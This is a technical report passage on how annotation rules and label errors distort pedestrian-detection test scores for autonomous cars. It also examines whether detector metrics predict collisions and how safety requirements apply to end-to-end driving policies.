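The annotation instructions differ between datasets. *nuScenes Revisited* (Fong, Liong and colleagues, 2025) describes how the nuScenes team worked. *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Kretzschmar and colleagues, 2019) does the same for the Waymo Open Dataset, and *The EuroCity Persons Dataset* (Braun, Krebs and colleagues, 2018) does so for camera images from 31 European cities.

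| | nuScenes | Waymo Open | EuroCity Persons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest or most distant person | At least one lidar or radar point | Lidar labels up to 75 m, scored only with at least one lidar point | 20 pixels tall |
| Partly hidden person | Box and a visibility rating | Camera box around the visible part | Box around the estimated whole body |
| Cyclist | No class for riders | Separate class | Rider, with a second box for the bicycle |
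| Wheelchair user | Separate class, not scored | No separate class | Rider |

The entry on Waymo's camera boxes comes from Waymo's own description, and the one on wheelchair users in nuScenes comes from the supplement to *nuScenes* (2020).

Annotation rules must also cover people shown on posters or in reflections. In EuroCity Persons, these are a separate class. In *CityPersons* (2017), annotators marked them as *ignore regions*, which do not count in the score. EuroCity Persons annotators also use ignore regions, for groups whose members they cannot tell apart.

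Some of these choices affect how the car drives. *MOTChallenge* (2020), a tracking benchmark, treats cyclists and skaters as targets just like people on foot. But in nuScenes, moving pedestrians average 1.3 m/s and moving bicycles 4 m/s. As with the electric scooter mentioned earlier, a planner that assumes walking speed mispredicts the rider's position, in this case by almost 9 metres in the 3.3 seconds a car needs to stop from 50 km/h.

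Scale AI, the company that annotated nuScenes, offers its customers several definitions of a pedestrian. The standard box encloses all the limbs, while a narrower one is only as wide as the shoulders. If a leg extends 30 centimetres beyond the shoulders, the narrower box omits that length, which is more than half of the 50-centimetre position error that Gauerhof and colleagues allowed. A third option, "pedestrian with object", includes people pushing bicycles, as the woman in the Tempe crash was.

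### One street under two sets of rules

Suppose a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels records nine people. The detector finds all five who are walking within 30 metres. It misses two people on a bench, a 1.2-metre-tall child standing 35 metres away, and a wheelchair user.

The usual EuroCity test for pedestrians includes only people who are taller than 40 pixels and less than 40 per cent hidden, so it excludes the child, who is 34 pixels tall. It also excludes the people on the bench, because it omits anyone sitting or lying, and the wheelchair user, because riders are a different class. Recall on the remaining five people is 100 per cent.

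Under the nuScenes rules, the people on the bench and the child count as pedestrians, assuming each has at least one sensor point. Recall is now five out of eight, or 62.5 per cent. The rules still exclude the wheelchair user. If everyone were included, recall would be 56 per cent with the same detector and image.

The rule for labelling partly hidden people can also affect whether a detection counts as correct. Both the EuroCity and Waymo tests require an overlap of about 0.5, which is the area shared by the detector's box and the labelled box divided by the total area they cover. Suppose a parked car hides the lower 60 per cent of a pedestrian, and the detector draws a box around the whole body. This matches the EuroCity label, which also covers the whole body. The Waymo label covers only the visible part, so the overlap is 0.4, and the test counts the pedestrian as missed and the detector's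 box as a false alarm.

### People left out of the test

According to Fong and colleagues, the nuScenes team discarded boxes without lidar or radar points because they probably belonged to hidden or distant objects. MMDetection3D, a toolkit for training detectors, also generally accepts only boxes with at least one such point. This is sensible for training, because a lidar detector can learn little from an empty box. In a test, however, it means that people whose boxes are empty don't count as missed when the detector fails to find them.

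Suppose 1,000 people are within the required detection range, and 50 of them have no sensor points. The detector misses those 50 and 10 others. The test includes only the other 950 people and gives a miss rate of 1.1 per cent, but the true rate is 6 per cent.

People behind parked cars are especially likely to lose their labels. The nuScenes lidar has 32 beams about 1.33 degrees apart. At 30.5 metres, the range calculated earlier for a car at 50 km/h, neighbouring beams are 71 centimetres apart. If only the top 30 centimetres of a person are visible above a car, all the beams miss them more than half the time. Unless the radar detects them, they then lose their label, even if they are visible to the camera and about to step into the road.

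Limits in pixels have a similar effect. The table shows the distance at which a standing person becomes too small to meet each limit, again for a focal length of 1,000 pixels. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2025) is the source for the KITTI limit.

| Limit | Adult, 1.7 m | Child, 1.1 m |
|---|---|---|
| 20 pixels (EuroCity, labelling) | 85 m | 55 m |
| 25 pixels (KITTI, labelling) | 68 m | 44 m |
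| 40 pixels (EuroCity, usual test) | 42.5 m | 27.5 m |

With the 40-pixel limit, a detector could miss every such child between 27.5 and 30.5 metres away and still get a perfect score. On the wet road in the earlier example, where the required range is 46.5 metres, it could also miss every adult between 42.5 and 46.5 metres away.

Engineers can avoid this by deriving the limit from the required range and having annotators label everyone within it. Annotators work on recordings, so they can label a person who is behind a van by checking later frames in which that person has stepped out.

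### How many labels are wrong

In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) relabelled four well-known datasets. Annotators went over each image three times to mark objects, and at least 11 people then chose a class for each one. The number of labelled objects in KITTI rose from 39,597 to 63,348. Experts searched 600 KITTI images and 500 Cityscapes images for objects missing from the original or new labels.

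| | KITTI | Cityscapes |
|---|---|---|
| Visible objects missing from the original labels | 41.5% | 11.1% |
| Visible objects missing from the new labels | 11.6% | 3.8% |
| Clear, larger objects missing from the original labels | 2.4% | 3.6% |

The last row covers objects at least 40 pixels tall whose class has a probability of at least 80 per cent in the annotators' combined answers. It gives their number relative to all the original labels. The difference between 41.5 and 2.4 per cent arises partly because KITTI's annotators marked some areas as "don't care" and did not label the objects there, and whether these omissions count as label errors depends on the annotation rule.

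The 2025 study found a similar spread for pedestrians in 1,497 KITTI images. The original labels included 896 pedestrians and missed 42 to 683 more, depending on the minimum size, the required agreement and whether "don't care" areas counted.

The choice of labels can also reverse a comparison between detectors. RT-DETR-L, trained on the original KITTI labels, had an average recall of 82.2 per cent against those labels and 36.9 per cent against the new ones. Grounding DINO is a general model that finds objects from a text description, and its recall rose from 50.7 to 61.7 per cent with the new labels. This moved it from fourth of six to first on KITTI, although the 2026 paper describes rankings as largely stable. The detectors trained on the original labels had probably learned to leave out the objects that KITTI's annotators left out.

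Annotators also disagree about objects they have all seen. For KITTI objects that experts considered clear members of their class, the annotators' answers gave that class an average probability of only 74 per cent. *ROAD-Waymo* (2024) also labels what road users are doing. It calls agreement difficult to define for such detailed labels, and experts settled the disputes.

The wording of the question also affects the labels. In the 2025 study, Penquitt and colleagues first asked whether an object was a pedestrian, then split this into two questions about whether it was a real human and what it was doing. When compared with the final labels, the single question introduced several hundred errors, and low-quality methods created more errors than they removed. This comparison is biased towards the split questions because the team built the final labels from the answers to them.

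The people who write the rules often work for a different company from those who apply them. For *Automotive Perception Software Development*, Heyn, Knauss and colleagues (2023) interviewed 19 people from three carmakers, a supplier and an annotation company. *RE for AI in Practice* (2025), a study with 14 interviews at six companies, piloted its questions at one firm that sets annotation requirements and another that produces annotations. An engineer who has calculated a detection range of 46.5 metres may therefore never speak to the person who decides that a distant figure is too small to label. Fong and colleagues write that Scale AI's quality checks for nuScenes are undocumented, and that their own team found several missing annotations despite those checks.

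### Testing for a miss rate of 0.1 per cent

Braun and colleagues required the number of objects that annotators missed, and the number they invented, each to be at most 1 per cent of the number of labels. This standard is demanding for annotators but too loose to confirm that a detector misses at most 0.1 per cent of people.

Suppose the test images show 100,000 people. The annotators label 99,000 of them and draw another 1,000 boxes where there is nobody. Such boxes do occur: *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes* (2025) found reflections and posters labelled as distant groups of people. Two detectors then take the test:

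| | Good detector | Bad detector |
|---|---|---|
| People missed | 100 (0.1%) | 1,000 (1%) |
| Of these, people with a label | 100 | 0 |
| Invented people not reported | 1,000 | 0 |
| Misses counted in the test | 1,100 (1.1%) | 0 |

The good detector fails and the bad one passes, although the bad one misses ten times as many people as the requirement allows. The bad detector is an extreme case, but training makes real detectors more like it. If the same annotators labelled the training images, a detector learns to skip the people they tend to skip and to report the posters they tend to label.

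More generally, let $a$ be the share of labels that are invented and $b$ the share of people without a label. If the numbers of people and labels are about equal, the true miss rate $m$ and the measured rate $\hat m$ satisfy

$$\hat m - a \;\le\; m \;\le\; \hat m + b.$$

If $b$ is 1 per cent, the true miss rate could still be 1 per cent even when a test records no misses. A larger test set does not help, because the number of label errors grows with it.

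A reviewer can find labels where there is no person by rechecking the 1,100 apparent misses, but finding people without a label means searching all the images again. Three rounds of marking still left 3.8 per cent of Cityscapes objects without a label, which suggests that annotators tend to overlook the same objects. If annotators overlooked people independently, two who each overlooked 1 per cent would together overlook only 0.01 per cent.

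### Labels made by other models

Automatic labelling is cheaper than manual labelling, but it can hide a detector's misses. *Scalable Scene Flow from Point Clouds in the Real World* (2021) mentions a dataset of more than 1,000 hours whose labels come from the car's own perception system. A test on such labels measures agreement with that system. If the system missed a pedestrian, the test records no error when a new detector misses the pedestrian too, and counts the detection as a false alarm when the new detector finds them.

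General models can also help find errors in human labels. In the 2026 study, Penquitt and colleagues compared Grounding DINO's detections with KITTI's original labels. Checking every detection without a matching label would uncover 99.99 per cent of the known label errors, but only 1.78 per cent of these detections point to one. A reviewer would have to check about 1.7 million boxes, or more than 230 per image. If the reviewer starts with the most confident detections and stops at the best balance between precision and recall, 57 per cent of the checked boxes reveal an error, but only 62 per cent of all errors are found. Three methods designed to find label errors did worse.

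People who review automatic labels can be biased towards the suggested class. When annotators saw a suggested class for kitchen objects in the COCO dataset, they were 16.8 percentage points more likely to choose it. There was no such increase on KITTI, so the bias seems to depend on how ambiguous the objects are.

*CROWD* (2026), a collection of dashcam recordings with automatic labels, used a more thorough check. A reviewer judged every box in a random sample of footage and drew boxes around objects the labelling program had missed. Reviewing only the existing boxes can reveal false detections but not missed objects.

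### Coverage, balance and independence

Teams also set requirements for the dataset as a whole, as Gauerhof and colleagues did for UK crossings. One such requirement is coverage, which means that the data include all the listed conditions. Sun and colleagues show why coverage matters: a lidar detector trained on suburban data from Phoenix and Mountain View scored 29.7 for pedestrians in San Francisco, while one trained in San Francisco scored 47.6. Both training sets followed the same labelling rules, but the San Francisco data also contained almost ten times as many pedestrian labels.

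Balance means having enough examples of each group. The *data card nuScenes* lists 208,240 labels for adults, 2,066 for children and 503 for wheelchair users. The nuScenes detection test combines adults, children, construction workers and police officers into one class, so a detector that found everyone except the children would have a recall of 99.1 per cent. A detector could also miss every wheelchair user without lowering its score, because the nuScenes team merged similar classes and dropped those with fewer than 10,000 labels. Developers therefore need a separate recall figure for each group that matters to safety.

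Test data are independent if the detector has not seen them during training. Braun and colleagues kept one frame every four seconds and split their recordings only where the car was moving faster than 7 km/h, so that the same pedestrian would rarely appear in both training and test images. Sun and colleagues took their test scenes from separate areas. These precautions prevent a detector from scoring well by memorising particular people or streets. However, the training and test labels still follow the same instructions and leave out the same kinds of people, so the labels are not independent.

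### Examples or a rule

Labelled data is arguably a specification by example. People also learn what a pedestrian is from examples, and Berry's proposal to measure agreement with human answers fits this view. The KITTI results also suggest that examples can convey a convention, such as which objects to leave out.

The argument against treating labelled data as the specification is that a specification should determine the right answer for new images, and a finite set of examples does not. Two detectors may agree on every labelled image but disagree about an electric scooter, and a dataset without scooters does not determine which detector is right. If the labels were the specification, it would also follow that no label could be wrong and that a detector that missed an unlabelled child would be correct. Auditing labels therefore requires a standard outside the data, such as the annotation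 rules or the judgement of several people.

For a safety requirement, the annotation instructions are a better candidate for the specification than the labels because they also apply to new images. The labels are evidence of how people apply the instructions. *Mixed Signals* (2025), a paper on another driving dataset, includes its instructions to annotators and a definition of each category. An engineer can compare such a document with the hazard analysis and check, for example, whether a category includes wheelchair users and whether any size limit excludes children within the stopping distance.

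Even detailed instructions leave the hardest decisions to the annotator. Under the EuroCity rules, annotators mark an ignore region if they doubt that something is a person. The test therefore excludes people who are hard to recognise, and limits based on human vision have the same problem.

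## Whether component scores predict system safety

Every derivation so far assumes that a detector with a better score on the derived property makes the car safer. A few researchers have tested this by putting different detectors into the same simulated car and counting collisions. The standard detector score is *average precision* (AP). Lowering a detector's confidence threshold usually raises recall (fewer missed objects) but lowers precision (more false detections), and AP summarises precision over all thresholds in one number.

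### Sixteen detectors in the same car

In *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2023), Schreier, Renz and colleagues trained eight lidar detectors and saved each one halfway through training and at the end. They tested each of the 16 versions on 36 routes of about 1.5 kilometres in dense traffic in the CARLA simulator, keeping the tracker, planner and controller the same. They then compared the detectors' scores with the number of collisions and with CARLA's driving score, which combines the share of the route completed with penalties for collisions and traffic violations.

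| Detector score | Correlation with driving score | Correlation with collisions |
|---|---|---|
| nuScenes Detection Score | 0.852 | 0.907 |
| Average precision | 0.805 | 0.903 |
| Average change in the planned path | 0.784 | 0.770 |
| AP adjusted for orientation errors | 0.742 | 0.894 |
| Change in the end point of the planned path | 0.703 | 0.653 |

The table omits the signs of the correlations. The nuScenes score gives half its weight to AP and half to errors in the position, size, orientation and speed of detected objects. Giving nearby objects more weight in AP raised its correlation with collisions to 0.955 but lowered its correlation with the driving score. Schreier and colleagues explain that this weighting rewards defensive cars, which complete less of their routes.

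These correlations are strong, but 16 detectors are too few to rank the scores reliably. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the nuScenes score's correlation of 0.852 runs from about 0.62 to 0.95, and it would be wider if it accounted for the 16 detectors coming from only eight designs.

The team also calculated the scores on sensor data from the test drives themselves. Scores from a dataset recorded by human drivers, such as KITTI, may predict collisions less well, but they would be much faster to get, since calculating the scores takes about four minutes and driving the routes takes three days.

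A correlation also does not provide a threshold. It shows that cars with poor detectors crash more often than cars with good ones over 54 kilometres of simulated driving, where crashes are common enough to count. A requirement for a real car concerns much rarer crashes, which may have different causes. Cars that a detector always misses, as in the stopped-car example, hardly change its AP.

### A braking test with twelve detectors

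In *USC*, Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2022) tested a score designed for safety. The first part of the score is the share of the real object, as seen from the car, that the predicted box covers. The second part falls below 1 if the detector places the object too far away. If every visible corner of an object is 20 metres away and the detector places it at 25 metres, the second part is 0.8. If the detector places it at 16 metres, the second part stays at 1, because that error would only make the car brake too early.

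The team tested 12 camera detectors in a simulated car that had to park itself while a pedestrian crossed its path, and ran 100 simulations with each detector. The correlation with the collision rate was 0.699 for AP, 0.806 for the nuScenes score, and 0.925 for an average of the nuScenes score and the new score.

This comparison is weaker than it looks. Ten of the 12 detectors were retrained versions of the same one, five with an ordinary training objective and five with an objective that rewards covering the whole object, so the correlation may largely reflect the difference between these two groups. The test also counted only collisions, and the car braked fully whenever the detector reported anything within braking distance, so a detector that reported obstacles everywhere would have had no collisions.

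A November 2026 experiment shows how hard it is to compare good detectors by their collisions. Pham Cong and colleagues developed a method that looks closely only where an object would change the driving plan. They compared it with four other ways of processing the images, testing each in 465 simulated runs. Their method had two collisions that braking could have prevented, and the other four each had between five and eight. If two methods were equally safe, a split at least as uneven as two to eight would occur about 11 per cent of the time. The differences in unnecessary hard braking were statistically significant, and the team presents the experiment as evidence about braking, not safety.

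### Nine cars out of ten

Suppose a car drives at 14 m/s towards a stationary car 30 metres ahead in its lane. Nine other cars are parked across the street, three of them at 10 metres and six at 40 metres. Detector A finds all the parked cars but misses the one in the lane. Detector B finds the car in the lane and the six distant parked cars but misses the three near ones.

| Score | Detector A | Detector B |
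|---|---|---|
| Recall | 90% | 70% |
| Recall weighted by 1/distance | 93% | 38% |
| Recall weighted by 1/time to collision | 0% | 100% |
| Braking needed for a missed object | 3.8 m/s² | 0 |

Weighting by distance makes the comparison worse here because the nearest cars are not in the way. Weighting by time to collision gives the right result because the parked cars, which are not on a collision course, get no weight. The 2022 paper *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective* combines an object's distance, how close it will come, and how long it will take to reach that point. ISCaP's risk-aware metrics go further by counting only the errors that matter in a particular scenario.

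The last row uses a formula from Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*. For a stationary obstacle at distance $d$, a car with speed $v$ and reaction time $t_r$ must brake at

$$a = \frac{v^2}{2(d - v\,t_r)}.$$

With the paper's reaction time of 0.3 seconds, the required braking is 3.8 m/s². If detector A misses the car for another second, the distance shrinks to 16 metres and the required braking rises to 8.3 m/s², more than the 7 m/s² available in the report's first braking example. The score is the highest required braking during the miss, so unlike recall, it distinguishes a brief miss from a dangerous one.

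Kaul and colleagues score each false detection by multiplying the average braking it would cause by how long it lasts. On nuScenes, the CenterPoint detector produced more false detections of cars than a system using the AB3DMOT tracker (40,172 compared with 36,239), but they would cause a third less unnecessary braking in total.

This score can be unrealistically high. The worst false detection required a loss of speed of 200 m/s (720 km/h), because the recorded car never responds to the false object and the required braking keeps growing after a real car would have stopped.

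The results also depend on which objects count as possible obstacles. The team first included every object that could reach the car's path within five seconds under generous limits on acceleration. About 90 per cent of the missed cars that the team rated critical under this test were never in the car's path. With a stricter test, which assumes that everyone keeps moving as predicted, critical misses across all the detectors fell from 2,946 to 47. But the stricter test can exclude a driver who is about to swerve into the lane. Kaul and colleagues recommend using their scores to find errors worth investigating, but say the scores cannot replace closed-loop tests.

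### Scoring the change in the plan

Instead of choosing weights, engineers can run a planner twice, once with the real objects and once with the detector's output, and compare the plans. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, trained a neural planner on 1.2 million recorded vehicle paths. It predicts a probability for each position the car might occupy over the next four seconds. Their score, PKL, adds up the differences between the two predictions:

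$$\text{PKL} = \sum_{\Delta} D_{KL}\big(p(x_{t+\Delta} \mid o^*) \,\|\, p(x_{t+\Delta} \mid o)\big).$$

Here $o^*$ is the list of real objects, $o$ is the detector's list, and $x_{t+\Delta}$ is the car's position after a time $\Delta$. The *KL divergence* $D_{KL}$ measures how much two probability distributions differ, so a perfect detector scores 0.

Philion and colleagues tested PKL by surveying people about 75 scenes, chosen because PKL and the nuScenes score differed on which of two sets of errors was more dangerous. Of 730 answers, 79 per cent matched PKL's ranking. The survey measured people's opinions of short clips, and some comments suggested that participants had misunderstood the task. It did not test whether cars crash less when their detectors have better PKL scores.

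A change of plan is not necessarily dangerous. Suppose that with the real objects the planner gives stopping a probability of 90 per cent and driving on 10 per cent, and that missing a pedestrian swaps these probabilities. PKL is then $0.8 \ln 9$, or about 1.76. If instead the road is clear and a false object raises the probability of stopping from 10 to 90 per cent, PKL is again 1.76. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) criticises PKL for equating a changed path with harm, and proposes measuring how much worse the error makes the result under the planner's own objectives.

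PKL can improve when a detector gets worse. In *Validation of Safety Metrics for Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving*, Rønnestad, Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2024) examined a scene in which a car turns right while two others cross in front of it. When they deleted the nearest car from one detector's output, that detector's PKL improved from 3.67 to 3.31. Across 894 scenes, PKL correlated only weakly (0.207) with a score based on distance, closest approach and time. At least one of the two scores must therefore be a poor measure of safety in many scenes.

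In principle, a score tied to the car's own planner should predict crashes better, because it accounts for what the car is about to do. In the example, detector A's miss is harmless if the car turns off before it reaches the stationary one, and detector B's misses matter if the car is about to park across the street. But as with searches in simulation, engineers have to start again when the planner changes. Average precision doesn't depend on the planner, so engineers can reuse it across vehicles, but it counts a harmless miss and a fatal one equally.

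So far, the evidence does not show that planner-based scores predict crashes better than AP does. In Schreier and colleagues' simulations, changes in the planned path predicted collisions less well than AP, possibly because averaging over a whole route hides the few changes that cause a crash. The simulations used only one kind of planner, so the results might differ with another. For end-to-end policies, *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) found no significant correlation between path errors on recorded data and driving quality in simulation.

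### Training a detector on driving rules

If a detector's ordinary scores predict harm poorly, engineers can train it directly on the system requirement. *Incorporating System-level Safety Requirements in Perception Models via Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Lane and colleagues, 2024) did this in the CARLA driving simulator with four rules: do not collide, keep enough distance, do not brake unnecessarily, and keep moving when the road is clear.

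Each rule is a formula that gives a penalty of 0 when the car complies and a larger penalty the worse the violation. The collision penalty is the square of the car's speed. The distance penalty is the amount by which the gap falls short of the braking distance. At 10 m/s with comfortable braking of 4 m/s², the car needs 12.5 metres to stop, so the penalty is 4.5 points per time step for a pedestrian 8 metres ahead and 100 for a collision at that speed.

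A rule affects the detector's training as follows:

1. The detector reports objects in a camera image, choosing each box and label at random according to its own probabilities.
2. A controller accelerates or brakes in response, and the simulator advances by a tenth of a second. A run has 100 such steps.
3. The program adds up the violations from each step to the end of the run.
4. If a wrong detection contributed to a violation, the program replaces it with the correct one and trains the detector towards that answer. The worse the violation, the larger the correction.

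The total reward is $r = \beta r_{pc} + (1-\beta) r_{rb}$, where $r_{pc}$ rewards accurate boxes, $r_{rb}$ comes from the rules, and $\beta$ sets their relative weight. The detector therefore still learns from correct labels, and the rules determine how much each label matters.

| Reward | Violations, clear | Violations, fog | Accuracy in the car's lane, clear | Accuracy elsewhere, clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
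| Accurate boxes only | 105.6 | 479.3 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| Rules only | 76.5 | 129.4 | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| Both | 102.3 | 164.0 | 0.78 | 0.68 |

Training on the rules alone reduced violations by 28 per cent in clear weather and by 73 per cent in fog, although the training runs contained no fog. It also made the detector less accurate in clear weather for objects outside the car's lane. The controller could only accelerate and brake, so those objects rarely affected the score. A car that also changes lanes would need to detect them accurately, and engineers would have to retrain the detector with the new controller.

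The last row contradicts the assumption behind component scores. In clear weather, the detector trained with both rewards was more accurate than the first detector, in the lane and elsewhere, but its total violations were only 3 per cent lower and its collision score was slightly higher. Fan and colleagues do not report the number of test runs or how much the results varied, so chance may explain some of these differences. The totals also add squared speeds to metres and accelerations, so they depend on the choice of units.

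A later method needs no simulator during training. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) changed the training objective so that covering the near side of an object matters more than covering the far side. The method was applied to SparseDrive, a model that learns detection and planning together. The share of planned paths that hit a recorded object fell from 0.111 to 0.078 per cent, but the nuScenes score also fell, from 52.43 to 51.46. A team that selected models by the nuScenes score would have rejected the version with fewer planned collisions. The test used recordings, in which other road users cannot react to the car.

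### Evidence from real roads

The same paper estimates how better detection would affect collisions at a real intersection. It starts from 10.95 collisions a year with human drivers, assumes that automated cars halve this to 5.48, and calculates that sharing data with roadside sensors would reduce it further to 2.67.

The last step multiplies the improvement in the detection score by

$$\beta = \rho\,\frac{\sigma_{\text{collisions}}}{\sigma_{\text{score}}},$$

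with an assumed correlation $\rho$ of −0.8. For $\sigma_{\text{collisions}}$, Liao and colleagues use $\sqrt{5.48}$, the random variation in collisions from year to year. But this variation would exist even if every car had the same detector, so it doesn't measure the effect of detection. The result also depends on how many intersections the calculation covers. For one intersection, the predicted reduction is 51 per cent. For 100 identical intersections taken together, the same formula predicts 5 per cent. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate rests on strong assumptions and call for long-term field studies.

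A field study would need detector scores and crash or near-miss rates for successive software versions. No company appears to have published both. Public documents mostly describe events on the road. Waymo's recall filings describe incidents and remedies, and the NTSB published the Uber car's classifications for only one crash. Even a company with all the data would struggle to isolate the detector's effect if it changed the planner in the same update.

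## End-to-end driving policies without a perception interface

An *end-to-end policy* is a single trained model that turns sensor data into a trajectory or driving commands. It need not report objects, so engineers may have no detections to score. In the braking example, the derived requirement was that the network reports a pedestrian standing in the lane 21 to 30 metres ahead. This requirement can't be applied to a network that outputs only steering and acceleration. Engineers can still require the car to brake whenever the images show such a pedestrian, but then they need a formula for that set of images, and nobody has one.

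With end-to-end policies, engineers also lose some of their tools for finding failures. Falsification still works because it needs only the simulated car's behaviour. But a perception error model changes the list of objects that perception passes to planning, and an end-to-end policy has no such list to change. The simulator therefore has to produce realistic images.

### Where the object list sits

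People use "end-to-end" for several designs. Let $x$ be the sensor data, $o$ the list of objects, $a$ the action, and $z$ the *features*, which are the network's internal numbers and have no agreed meaning.

| Design | How the action arises | Role of the object list |
|---|---|---|
| Separate modules | $a = \pi(o)$ | The planner's only view of other road users |
| Modules trained jointly | $a = \pi(o, z)$ | One input among several |
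| End-to-end with auxiliary outputs | $a = \pi(z)$, $o = h(z)$ | By-product |
| Fully end-to-end | $a = \pi(z)$ | None |

With separate modules, a limit on the errors in the list $o$ also limits what can go wrong with the action $a$. If the planner also receives the features $z$, it may learn to rely on them and ignore the list, so a correct list no longer guarantees a suitable action. Auxiliary outputs may help during training, but removing them from the finished car would not change how it drives.

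### What the companies use

Tesla uses the third design. In the talk *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, Elluswamy (2025), the head of the company's AI team, says the cars no longer perform explicit perception of vehicles or road boundaries. Elluswamy argues that the interface between perception and planning loses important information, such as how uncertain a detection is, and that programmers cannot write down what people want from a driver. In one example, a car has to choose between driving through a large puddle and moving into the oncoming lane, which is clear for a long way ahead.

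This is also a serious objection to deriving requirements from a list of objects, because the list contains only what somebody thought to include. Waymo's car on the flooded road detected the water but had no suitable rule for it. Tesla began sending version 15 of its driving software to customers in November 2026. This version has an upgraded end-to-end network and still requires a supervising driver, according to 凤凰网's *特斯拉FSD V15首批推送* (2026), a Chinese news report.

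Waymo also trains its driving model end to end, but the model produces explicit objects and road elements alongside its features. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the company uses them to validate the model's decisions while the car drives. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (August 2026) argues against going from pixels to steering without these explicit outputs, because it is hard to understand how such a system reaches its decisions. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, who heads Waymo's onboard software, says that even the largest models hallucinate and that a car cannot reload and try again.

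Waymo and Tesla take more similar approaches than this dispute suggests (Understanding AI, *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*). They differ less in how they train the model than in whether anything in the car checks its decisions against an explicit representation of the road.

NVIDIA's Alpamayo models write a sentence of reasoning before they produce a trajectory, so engineers can inspect that text instead of an object list. The British company Wayve has long promoted a single learned driving model. Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance systems, has argued for combining separate components with explicit safety rules.

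### A property of the features

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, found a way to verify part of such a network without defining a set of images. Their network, developed by Audi, turns a camera image into the next point the car should drive to. The property they wanted was that the network never suggests steering far to the left when the road bends to the right. They proceeded as follows:

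1. Choose a layer near the output, and call its features $z$.
2. Have people label images as "bends right" or not, and train a small classifier $c(z)$ to predict these labels from the features.
3. Record the smallest and largest value of each feature over the training images. These ranges define a set $S$.
4. Verify only the remaining layers $g$, by proving that
$$\forall z \in S:\; c(z) = 1 \Rightarrow g(z) \notin \text{Bad},$$
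where "Bad" contains the outputs that steer far to the left.
5. In the car, check that the features of each new image lie in $S$, and raise a warning if they do not.

The verifier analyses only a few layers and processes no pixels. Under these assumptions, the team proved the property. They could not prove that the network never suggests driving straight on in a right-hand bend, and suspect that the network itself is at fault.

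The weak point is the assumption that the classifier recognises every right-hand bend. The classifier and the steering output use the same features, so an error in the earlier layers can make both wrong. Suppose low sun causes those layers to compute the features of a straight road from an image of a right-hand bend. The classifier then outputs "not right", so the proof does not cover this image. The network steers straight on, and the monitor raises no warning because the features resemble those of an ordinary straight road.

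Cheng and colleagues account for such errors with a probability $\gamma$ that the road bends right and the classifier misses it. The guarantee then holds with probability $1 - \gamma$, provided the network also behaves safely on the training images that the classifier gets wrong. This figure can be misleading for rare conditions. If 2 per cent of images show a right-hand bend and the classifier misses all of them, $\gamma$ is only 0.02, so the guarantee would hold with 98 per cent probability even though the proof would cover no right-hand bends.

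For some conditions, the team could not train a useful classifier. A classifier for whether there were vehicles in adjacent lanes did hardly better than a coin flip. The proposed explanation is that a network discards information that does not affect its output. If a pedestrian classifier did this badly on a policy that has to brake for pedestrians, that would be a warning sign, because the policy's late layers should contain some information about a pedestrian in the road.

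### Does the policy use its auxiliary outputs?

*Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (Elluswamy, 2026) describes auxiliary outputs as mainly a debugging tool. If the car passes too close to a parked vehicle, engineers can use them to check whether the model misjudged the geometry. Elluswamy also suggests that these outputs help guarantee how the model performs in rare situations. They can do this only if the trajectory depends on the same information as the outputs.

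The closest available test concerns ORION, a driving model that writes a description of the scene, a list of important objects and a driving decision before it plans a path. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *VLADriveBench*, replaced this text and recorded how the planned path changed on an empty road in the CARLA simulator:

| Inserted text | Steps with a shorter planned path | Average change over 3 seconds |
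|---|---|---|
| Text that had accompanied braking | 81.9% | −0.44 m |
| The same words in random order | 81.4% | −0.43 m |
| The word "depicts", repeated | 90.4% | −0.85 m |

The text affected the path, but not through its meaning. At many steps, changing the text's list of objects and driving decision didn't change the path, while changing its generic description of the scene did. A team could therefore require ORION to list every pedestrian, and meet that requirement, without making the car more likely to brake for one.

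This is one research model, and Tesla's outputs may be more closely linked to its driving. To find out, engineers would have to change the features that encode a pedestrian and see whether the car still brakes. A requirement on the object list has a clearer purpose at Waymo, which uses the objects to validate the planned path.

### Rules for the trajectory

Engineers can also set rules for the planned trajectory, whatever model produced it. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which researchers at Mobileye proposed in 2017, is the best-known set of such rules. Its minimum distance to a vehicle ahead is

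$$d_{\min} = \max\left\{0,\; v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_r} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}\right\}.$$

Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and $\rho$ is the rear car's response time. The formula assumes the worst case, in which the rear car accelerates at $a$ throughout the response time and then brakes at only $b_r$, while the front car brakes at $b_f$. Suppose both cars drive at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with $\rho = 0.5$ s, $a = 2$ m/s², $b_r = 5$ m/s² and $b_f = 8$ m/s². The distance is then $10.25 + 44.1 - 25$, or about 29.4 metres.

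A program can check this rule in a fraction of a second, but it needs the front car's position and speed as inputs. If the speed input is 2 m/s too high, the required distance falls to 24.1 metres. If the front car is missing from the input, the rule requires no distance. The rule needs an object list even if the end-to-end policy does not, so the derived requirements on perception now apply to the system that supplies the list. Jackson and colleagues point out in *Certified Control* that this is usually the car's full perception system, which is too complex to verify.

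### A separate check on the planned path

Jackson and colleagues considered and rejected one alternative, a small checker with simpler perception of its own. They want a checker to be simple enough to verify, to intervene only when necessary, and to catch dangers in a wide range of conditions. A checker that brakes for every nearby lidar reflection would stop for snowflakes, but if it ignored sparse reflections, it could miss a motorcycle. A checker that could tell the two apart would no longer be simple.

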